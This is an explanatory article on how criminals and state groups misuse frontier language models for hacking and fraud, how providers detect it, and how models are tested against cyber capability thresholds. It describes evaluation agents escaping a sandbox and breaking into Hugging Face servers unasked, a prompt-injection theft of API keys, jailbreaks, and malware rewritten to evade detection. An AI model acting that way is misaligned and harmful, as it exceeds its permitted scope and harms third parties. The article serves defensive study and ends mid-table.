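# Misuse of frontier language models for cyberattacks and fraud, and how providers try to detect it

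## What misuse is and what a provider can see

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and write code. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Providers are the companies that run them and give users access, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model that can improve a business letter or repair a broken program can also improve a phishing message (a fraudulent message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file) or repair malware. Since early 2024, providers have been finding spies, criminals and fraudsters among their users and closing their accounts. How much the models help these people is disputed, as is how well providers can tell them apart from other users.

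### Ways to reach a model

Most people use a model through a chat window. They type, the model replies, and they decide what to do with the reply. Businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The software identifies itself with a secret code called an API key, and the provider bills the key's owner. Many other companies' products work this way, so the provider may not know who is typing into them. Programmers also use coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a computer.

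An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold passes the model a goal, and the model replies with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a command or open a web page. The scaffold carries out the call and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done or somebody stops it. In the test environment that OpenAI describes in its technical report on a July 2026 incident, the tools were a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a software package installer, all standard tools for programmers. Some scaffolds are built for attacks, and Anthropic notes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that anyone can download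 them.

### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe a cyberattack as a chain of stages. Suppose a developer has left a working password inside a software company's phone app. An attacker downloads the app along with thousands of others and searches them for passwords (reconnaissance), then uses the one in this app to log in to the company's cloud account (initial access). The attacker looks for a more powerful account (privilege escalation) and for other machines to move to (lateral movement), and adds a private login in case the company changes the password (persistence). The attacker then copies out the customer database (exfiltration) and threatens to publish it unless the company pays (extortion).

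The company is invented, but the routine is close to one Anthropic found among suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money for it. One operator had collected 1.8 million Android apps to search. In one break-in, the attackers used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A model can help at every stage, often with tedious work such as understanding an unfamiliar system or writing a script to copy a database. Anthropic thinks the danger lies more in this speed and breadth across all stages of an attack than in new ways to break in.

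Fraud has fewer stages than a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) divides one job scam, probably run from Cambodia, into a ping, a zing and a sting. The ping is the cold contact, in this case a text message promising high pay for trivial work, sent to apparently random British phone numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The scammers offered more than $5 for liking a single TikTok video, although some sellers charge under $10 for a thousand likes. The zing builds the recruit's enthusiasm, with a "mentor" on a messaging app and much talk of earnings and bonuses. In the sting, the recruit has to pay a deposit or a handling fee to unlock larger rewards. The scammers used the model mostly to translate between Chinese and the victims' languages. Viewed individually, many of those requests would look like ordinary correspondence.

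### Misuse, and what it is not

Misuse is the use of a model by someone who intends harm or who breaks the provider's rules against it. Whether a request is misuse depends more on the person sending it than on its wording. A security tester with a client's permission and an attacker without it may send identical requests, but only the attacker is misusing the model.

The half of the definition about rules is useful when intent is unclear. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network near the Cambodian town of Poipet. Some of the network's chats mentioned workers' debts, apparent detention and escape attempts, so some of the people writing to victims may have been captives themselves. It would be strange to say that a trafficked worker intends the fraud as the boss does, but the use still breaks the rules and robs someone, so it counts as misuse whether or not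 the worker is guilty.

Attacks in which the model's user is the victim are different from misuse, although the same reports often cover both. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read while it works for someone else, and the model follows them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who did this to a company that tests AI systems. The planted instructions made the company's automated test system reveal its API keys. A separate group sold "discounted" access to Anthropic's model Claude, but buyers got a different company's model and a program that stole their passwords.

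In practice, attacks on users and misuse overlap. Stealing a customer's API key is an attack on a user, and criminals who then use the key to run their own attacks are misusing the model. They do this at the owner's expense and under the owner's name, so the provider's records may show only an unusual rise in that customer's activity.

Misuse also differs from harm that a model causes without being asked to. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by independent experts, distinguishes the two. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use requires someone who intends harm, while a malfunction occurs when the system fails or operates outside its intended limits.

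An incident in the summer of 2026 tests that line. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a practice target from inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Some exercises may have had no solution; OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for software packages, reached the internet through it, and looked for the answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets. OpenAI found that the agents used login credentials that the platform's users had exposed online, along with further unknown flaws, to run code on 41 of the platform's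 production server workers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day and told the public on 21 July.

This was not misuse by the definition above, because OpenAI had asked for attacks on practice targets and nobody had asked for one on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". People did make mistakes that let the attack continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it, which showed poor judgement rather than intent to harm. Hugging Face could not tell the incident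 from misuse. It reported a crime to the police and guessed that the attacker had used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching.

The incident shows that agents can now do this, and OpenAI expects threat actors (people or groups who carry out attacks or fraud) to direct groups of agents at chosen targets. Because the safeguards were off, the incident is poor evidence about what a paying customer could get a model to do. OpenAI has since found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same exercises can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. That figure is for agents that stray on their own, and an attacker who deliberately pushes the agent is a harder test.

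### The provider's vantage point

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that threat actors mostly used the company's models after acquiring internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before releasing finished malware or posts. The report therefore places model providers between email and internet companies upstream and social media platforms downstream. A provider may hold the draft of a fraudulent message before anyone has received it.

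That description dates from when most misuse went through a chat window, and it fits agents somewhat less well. When an agent breaks into a network, the model issues each tool call and generally receives the results, so the provider can have a record of the intrusion as well as the preparations. This is presumably why Anthropic's 2026 case studies can describe in such detail what attackers did inside their victims' systems.

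However, a provider can have a record of misuse without noticing it. OpenAI found two of the state-linked hacking groups in its 2024 report through outside tips, the Poipet investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and a scam text happened to reach one of OpenAI's own investigators. In the Hugging Face case, the victim raised the alarm first, although the company whose computers were running the agents had the fuller record all along. Those were internal tests, without the monitoring that covers customers. So I don't think a provider's early view of misuse gives early warning unless a person or an automated system is checking the records.

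A provider can see users' requests and any files that come with them, and people give away a surprising amount in both. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, likely working from China, who uploaded a report that set out their strategy for influencing opinion and keeping their fake accounts from being noticed. The provider can also see the model's replies, which show what it supplied and what it refused. When the model is used as an agent, its tool calls also show the commands it tried to run.

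A provider can also see an account's email address, its means of payment, the network addresses it connects from and the hours it is active. These details can link the account to activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. But users can easily obscure some of these details. The operators in China used VPNs, services that hide where a connection comes from, and OpenAI (2025) linked several malware-writing accounts to a single Russian-speaking operator who used proxies, which do much the same. A stolen API key hides the user even better, because every detail attached to it is genuine but belongs to someone else.

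These records don't contain the user's real purpose, so a provider has to infer it and can mistake legitimate work for misuse or miss actual misuse. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse an intrusion into its systems, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs it submitted were full of real attack commands. Its investigators used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

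A provider also cannot see what its users do with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two operations that appear to have used, or tried to use, a second American laboratory's models as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes more generally that threat actors may use different models at different steps. When someone splits the work this way, each provider sees only the part done on its own models, and no provider sees the part done on an open-weight model.

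Once a scammer copies a message into WhatsApp, the provider usually learns what happened next only if the scammer comes back and talks about it. OpenAI estimated from the Poipet network's chats that the network had dealt with perhaps hundreds of targets. OpenAI also read of individuals losing thousands of dollars, but it could not verify those losses and does not know the total. Figures for harm in providers' reports often rest on what criminals tell a chatbot or each other about how much they have made.

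### Threat reports since 2024

The first public account bans came on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate, look up public information and fix code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described the help they got as "limited, incremental". OpenAI published a report on covert influence campaigns in May, and by October it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year. It published further reports in February, June and October 2025 and in February and June 2026, while Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), still found no new tactics among the hackers it had banned, but a month later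 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which its model carried out attacks with few of the steps left to people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in its latest collection, which it had picked for being notable and new. It also reported that lone individuals were now running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

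## How much a model adds to an attack

Anthropic's statement about lone individuals is a claim about uplift, which is the extra harm a threat actor can do with a model beyond what they could have done without it. People often forget to make this comparison. Criminals already share ready-made password stealers, so someone who gets a working one from a model may have saved only ten minutes, even though the output looks alarming. Someone who can now find their way around a stranger's cloud account, and never could have without the model, has gained far more, even if every command the model ran is in a public manual.

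Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and its September 2026 cases show roughly what it means by each. One attacker went from first access at a business software company to bulk theft of its data within hours (speed). AI agents working for a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours (scale). A group that appears to spy for Russia stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, took it apart over several days and learned details of the drone maker's suppliers and an unannounced product (depth). Nobody observed the same attackers attempting these operations without Claude, so the amount of uplift is Anthropic's judgement.

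Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They set 157 people a series of hacking exercises, including three complete attack chains, and let a randomly chosen half use leading models of 2025. Access to the models mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people finished a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. Half of the people with access encountered refusals.

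That result went out of date within a month of its publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to the coding agent Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge. So anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve exercises that hardly anyone in the trial managed. The exercises had no active defender, so they are a weaker guide to attacks on a company whose security team is monitoring its systems.

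It is also unclear who gains most. The RAND trial found tentative evidence that novices do, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which 120 teams with AI agents competed against 958 teams without them. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The teams that brought agents may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the contest is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

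### The argument in five premises

Providers don't claim that hacking tools used to be hard to find. Their argument that models change the threat, and that they themselves should do something about it, runs roughly like this:

1. Models can do skilled attack work.
2. Skilled labour was what limited attacks.
3. Attackers hand that work to models.
4. Defenders do not gain equally fast.
5. Providers can notice the misuse and interrupt it.

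RAND's retest is good evidence that models can do the work. The argument also depends on the claim that attackers are limited by a shortage of skilled labour, which is easier to accept without scrutiny. If attackers had all the skilled people they needed, or if something else was holding them back, models would be supplying something that attackers already had enough of.

In Anthropic's version, cyber operations have historically been limited by the supply of working exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of a software flaw) and of people skilled enough to use them. Both depend on expert time, which costs money.

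### What a cheaper attack changes

An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success (p) times the payoff (V) exceeds the cost of the attempt (c):

p × V > c

The break-even payoff is therefore c / p, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose, as an invented example, that attacking one company takes $500 of a skilled person's time and works 2% of the time. The attacker spends an average of $25,000 per success, so a target has to be worth more than that. If a model does the same work for $20 with the same success rate, the break-even payoff falls to $1,000. A dental practice that wasn't worth an expert's time is now worth attacking. An attacker with $10,000 could previously try 20 targets and would probably get into none of them. With the model, the same money pays for 500 attempts, about ten of which would succeed.

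The model can lower the break-even payoff even if it succeeds less often than the expert it replaces. At a quarter of the expert's success rate, the break-even payoff would be $4,000, less than a sixth of the payoff needed with the expert. Hiring the expert would be the better choice only if the model's success rate fell below 0.08%, or one attempt in 1,250.

Other costs can reduce the effect. Suppose every successful attack also costs $3,000 for negotiating with the victim and laundering the money, and a model can't lower this. The break-even payoff then falls from $28,000 to $4,000, a sevenfold drop instead of a twenty-five-fold one. As the break-in itself gets cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what attackers were spending their money on.

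Real payoffs can be much larger than any of these sums. The telecoms company Verizon found in its yearly study of data breaches that the median ransom payment was $139,875, although nearly 70% of victims did not pay (Insurance Journal, 2026). Companies that can pay that much were often already worth attacking when attacks cost more, so the newly profitable victims should mostly be smaller. Anthropic expects this too, writing that cheaper operations make "previously marginal targets viable". Some attackers don't pay for the model at all. One hacktivist, a person who hacks for a political cause, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys.

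### Finding the expensive stages

A model adds little to an attack if it only makes an easy stage easier. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out a method built around this point. It argues that the main danger from frontier models is a collapse in the effort needed for stages that used to be slow or require experts. The paper proposes tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

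The method has four steps. The researchers first choose seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then identify the stages of each attack that require the most resources. Next they choose tests that show whether a model reduces the resources needed for those stages, for instance by saving time or letting a less expert person do the work. Finally they run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model reduces the resources needed for attacks.

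To check where the bottlenecks were, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 notorious attacks since 2010. These included Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The experts estimated how many working days a Google security specialist of middling skill would need to repeat each stage without AI, and what else the attacker would have to buy. The team priced the labour at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

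| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malware or exploit | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the malware from outside | 3 | 6% |
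| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 18% |

The 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds inflates the last row. Without it, the share for actions on objectives falls to 11%.

The estimates fit the claim that expert time was the scarce input, at least for attacks of this size. However, the survey was likely to support this claim anyway, because it mostly counted working days and left out money laundering. The 13 attacks are also among the most damaging on record, and building something like Stuxnet requires a different budget from sending fake invoices.

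The table also shows that a model can save only so much by helping with one or two stages. If the costs of the invented $500 attack divide up in the same way, and a model did all of the reconnaissance and weaponization for free, the attack would still cost $225 and the break-even payoff would be $11,250. Getting the cost down to $20 would require savings at nearly every stage. Halving the cost of all seven stages would save more than making weaponization free. This is a good reason to take seriously Anthropic's view that the danger lies more in help across the whole attack chain than in new exploits.

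### Whether skilled labour was the limit

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined how criminals were taking up AI, using a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. It found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier to ordinary cybercrime, because the barrier was already low. Most cybercrime runs on scripts, website templates and rented services that other people made. Beginners gained little from asking a chatbot for code when they could use a ready-made script, and most of the people who did benefit could already program.

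Hughes and colleagues say a key obstacle to growth is the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out (turning stolen data or access into money the criminal can spend). Collier advised industry "don't panic yet" in a statement from the University of Edinburgh.

Some evidence points the other way, even for ordinary crime. ITPro's *The Dark Web's battle against a digital skills shortage* describes a service that warned criminals about dishonest sellers of stolen data, and whose development fell badly behind because it lacked skilled coders. This is only an anecdote, and a stronger reason for caution is that Hughes and colleagues left out state hackers and serious organised crime, the groups likely to carry out the difficult intrusions. Forums are also an incomplete record of success, since someone whose AI agents are making money has little reason to tell competitors.

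It is too broad to say that a shortage of skilled people limited attacks. A model adds little to mass-market crime, because criminals could already buy the skill in packaged form. But skilled people probably were the limit for break-ins that require making sense of an unfamiliar network, which no ready-made script can do. The boring work complicates this distinction, because much of it takes labour too. Hughes and colleagues point out that legitimate companies are putting a lot of effort into AI tools for administration, which criminals can also use. Cashing out is harder to automate, and it also requires bank accounts and people willing to lend them, which a model can't supply.

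### The 832 banned accounts

If models now supply the skill, how dangerous a user is should depend less on their own skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested something close to this using Anthropic's records of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The study included only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

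Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts. Up to 35 points were for the threat, based on how clear the user's bad intent was, how skilled they seemed and how hard they tried to avoid detection. Up to 35 more were for how far the model could enable the harm, with extra weight for coding agents and the API because they allow automation. The last 30 were for actual or potential impact.

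Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead to avoid this. They imagine an inexperienced user who plays around with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. Multiplication would give a score of zero because the user has no bad intent, but Anthropic would still want to know about the exploit. Because the factors are added, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't directly measure uplift, since it doesn't compare what users did with what they could have done without Claude.

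About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement through a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, mostly through a shift from low to medium.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic got better at spotting attackers who were already inside a network, the later group would include more of those accounts even if the population of attackers hadn't changed. Closer investigation would also turn up more evidence of intent and impact, both of which add points. And because the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, it can't show what share of all attackers are dangerous, or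 whether their number is growing.

Still, the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. That number would probably have gone up if investigators had only been writing fuller files. Activity also shifted towards work inside networks, with searches for a victim's user accounts becoming 8.9% more common and phishing falling by 8.6%. Some of the rise is probably real, but the study can't show how much.

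Guru and colleagues conclude that an attacker's technical skill is a poor guide to how much a model helps them. They removed the skill rating from the total risk score and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was r = 0.28 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Squaring this shows that about 8% of the variation in risk goes along with skill.

That result is what one would expect if models were replacing skill, but there are more ordinary explanations. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tool use, and a rough grade weakens any correlation. Selection could also weaken it. The most skilled attackers may avoid being caught, while unskilled users enter the sample only if they do something bad enough for Anthropic to ban and document. Both effects remove cases that would make skill look important. There is also no comparable figure from before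 attackers had models, so skill may never have been a good guide.

### Old methods, faster

A sceptic can argue that attackers are doing what they always did, only faster. The best support for this view is OpenAI's October 2025 report, which found no new tactics. In one case, a Russian-speaking malware developer got nothing from OpenAI's models, as far as the company could tell, that he could not have found in several public places. The models refused his openly malicious requests, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably put them together elsewhere. In another, a Chinese-language group that sent phishing messages discussed in some detail how to encrypt its malware's traffic, but then used a single unchanging key. WPTV reported that Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters every case showed "incremental efficiency gains,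 not new capabilities".

Later data from another provider, Anthropic, show the same pattern. Verizon worked with Anthropic on records of users Anthropic had banned, and TechTarget reports that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Verizon's researchers concluded that AI was mostly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", as quoted in Insurance Journal. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of the operations it described had depended on an entirely novel technique.

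This is a serious objection, because uplift is measured against what attackers could do without the model. If attackers already had the methods and defenders already know how to spot them, the model adds little, and a company worried about AI attacks should mostly take the same security measures it needed ten years ago: installing updates, protecting passwords and watching the network.

Newer evidence has weakened part of the objection. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit in criminal hands that Google believes was developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. This exploit let an attacker get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims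 at once. Google told the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The criminals' code was full of textbook-style explanatory comments and included a severity rating that a model had apparently made up. The flaw also suited a language model. Automated scanners are good at finding errors that make a program crash, but this one didn't. The developer had written in an exception that contradicted the purpose of the security check, and finding it meant understanding what the program was supposed to do.

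The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, and attackers may never have used it on a victim. The comments and the invented rating show that a model probably wrote the code, but they are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

Anthropic's September 2026 cases are stronger evidence on that point. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search the software of network devices for flaws around the clock. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and in its own laboratory the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The hacktivist with the stolen API keys used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. These cases don't contradict Anthropic's statement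 about novel techniques, because breaking in through an unknown flaw is an old technique. But each new flaw is one that defenders haven't patched, and both the group and the hacktivist found theirs with few people.

Speed alone can also defeat a defence that relies on attackers being slow. The Russian group that took the drone software had agents test whether security products detected its malware, and rewrite it until they didn't. Detecting known malware is useful largely because it forces attackers to spend time building something new, so the agents' speed mattered even if all their tricks were familiar. Fast attackers also benefit when organisations are slow to fix flaws. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that the median time organisations took to fix critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit rose from 32 days to 43.

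Cheaper labour for attackers would matter even if models never found another new flaw. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the yearly cost of cybercrime, including online fraud, at about $500 billion: roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs to businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence. If AI made existing methods efficient enough to raise the total by 20%, that would add about $100 billion a year. A 2% increase would still add $10 billion, the paper's high estimate for the damage from the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak.

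They do not claim that AI has caused any such increase, and such a claim would be hard to check. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many victims never report their losses, so a rise of a few per cent would be too small to detect. By April 2026 OpenAI's tone was darker than Flossman's. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that malicious actors are using AI to scale up attacks, lower barriers to entry and increase sophistication. Total crime figures can't show which description is more accurate, because tens of billions of dollars in extra damage could go unnoticed in steady totals, and losses could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

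## When a model counts as dangerous for cybersecurity

AI-enabled crime could take years to show up in statistics, so the largest providers try to judge a model before they release it. They write down capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. They then test whether the model has crossed one, which can happen before anyone has misused it.

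One reason to act this early is that some harm can't be undone. Closing an account doesn't remove an exploit that its owner has already saved. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the provider can't switch the copy off. The other reason is that delaying a finished model is expensive, so a company that waits until then to decide what is too dangerous has a motive to find the model safe. Thresholds only partly solve this, because the same company writes them, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them.

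### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches one of them, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do that by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

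OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The first is that the model can write working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. (A hardened system is one deliberately made difficult to attack.) The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI also requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, whether or not it plans to release the model. These safeguards matter because models can do damage during a company's own tests, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

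In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could be High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is the first it has rated Critical.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It encrypted saved copies of the model and added monitoring that can stop an agent in the middle of a task. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

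So the threshold affected OpenAI's actions, with some drawbacks, but the company can also revise the threshold. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra had come close to Critical.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the "critical capability level" for cyber if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to what people worry about than OpenAI's wording, but it is harder to test because somebody has to estimate who would use the model and how much damage they would do. Google therefore also sets a lower alert threshold, and a model that scores above it gets a closer look. In November 2025, Google found that Gemini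 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level. A model that reaches the critical level needs better protection for its weights and, before general release, a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold in 2025. It listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating and suggested that staged access might suit models that were very good at them. When Anthropic withheld a model over its hacking ability in April 2026, it said the policy had not required this.

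The labels are therefore hard to compare across companies. A model that OpenAI rates Critical may be no more dangerous than one that Anthropic leaves unrated. The top label is also a poor guide to ordinary attacks, which mostly use familiar techniques on poorly defended victims. High is more relevant to those attacks because it concerns scale.

### What the law adds

Two sets of rules now require companies to have commitments like these, although neither sets a maximum test score for models. Providers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk of "cyber offence" for their most capable models, define their own risk levels, decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the cyber offence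 risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers to entry.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helped a thousand criminals steal $500,000 each would cause $500 million in damage, but each theft would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

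### Tests on puzzles and real flaws

Until recently, providers relied heavily on capture-the-flag puzzles. The tester hides secret text behind a deliberately flawed program, and the model has to break in and read it. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's set in August 2025, and a successor scored 76% three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has retired the puzzles because recent models score too well for the results to distinguish between them. The puzzles were also easier than real attacks in one way, because each contained a flaw that someone had put there for the model to find.

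Harder tests use flaws from real software. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a short description and the developers' published fix, and must write a working exploit for it. Astra scored 100%.

Astra probably achieved some of that result by remembering flaws from its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead. So OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

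To test whether Astra met the Critical threshold, OpenAI's experts gave it hardened versions of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the official release's security features. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also got full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

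The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and its finds included a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also did better on the challenges Irregular had labelled hard (39%) than on the medium ones (30%), so even specialists find it difficult to predict what a model will struggle with.

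OpenAI stretched the evidence a little, in the cautious direction, when it rated Astra Critical. The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the successes that OpenAI describes in detail are against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results don't add enough other systems to meet the threshold. But browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, and a model that breaks into both within two days can probably break into others.

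### Tests on simulated networks

Breaking one program is only part of an attack, so testers also build cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

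AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results on the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

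| Test | Task | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code; four attempts each | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
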